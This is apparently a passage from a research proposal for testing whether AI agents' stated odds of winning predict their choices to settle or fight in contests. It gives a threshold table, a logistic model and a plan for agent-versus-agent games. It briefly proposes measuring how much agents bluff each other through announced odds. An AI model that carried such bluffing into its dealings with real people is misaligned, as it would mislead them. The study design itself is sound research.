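A test combining these parts would use a contest with a clear winner, such as a card game or a debate before a reliable judge, so that researchers could check the stated odds against results. Each agent would receive some private information and privately state its chance of winning. It would then see an offer and the cost of fighting, and choose to settle or fight. With an offer of *x* and a cost of *c*, it should fight when its chance of winning is above *x* + *c*. Three offers and three costs would give these thresholds.

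| Cost of fighting | Offer of 20% | Offer of 40% | Offer of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the prize | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| 10% of the prize | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% of the prize | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The thresholds of 50% and 70% each appear twice, once with a high cost and once with a better offer. A risk-neutral agent would treat the two versions alike. If an agent fights more often in one version, it is weighing costs and offers differently. With 100 decisions in each of the nine cells, chance could move an observed rate by up to about ten percentage points, so detecting small differences would require larger samples.

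Half of the agents should state their odds just before choosing, and the other half in a separate conversation, since earlier studies disagree about which is better. Researchers could then fit a curve for each model:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{fight}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(p) - \gamma\,\text{logit}(x+c)$$

The agents with the gradual curve in the payment dispute have *α* = 0 and *β* = *γ* = 1. An agent with *β* near zero would ignore its stated odds when choosing, and one with *γ* near zero would ignore the stakes. A negative *α* would usually mean that the agent leans towards settling.

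The fitted curve should then predict decisions that the researchers did not use to fit it, including some with new offers, costs and wordings. It needs to predict them more accurately than two simpler methods do. The first takes the stated odds literally and predicts a fight whenever they are above the threshold. The second uses only the offer and the cost. If the curve does no better than the second method, the stated odds add nothing to the forecast.

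After that, the agents should play each other. Their separate curves predict how often each pair will end up in conflict, as in the payment dispute, but the actual rate may differ if the agents' choices are linked or if they can negotiate. Having the agents announce odds to each other, as well as report them privately, would show how much they bluff and whether opponents believe them.

The researchers should run one version of the games in which one side can start a fight alone and another in which both must choose it. In the second version, agents could reconsider after learning that their opponent was willing to fight, which would show whether they lower their estimates as Fey and Ramsay expect. The dice game would be an easy first check. Two agents that consider only their own rolls would both agree to play about a quarter of the time, while two that fully account for what the other's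 willingness to play implies would never play.
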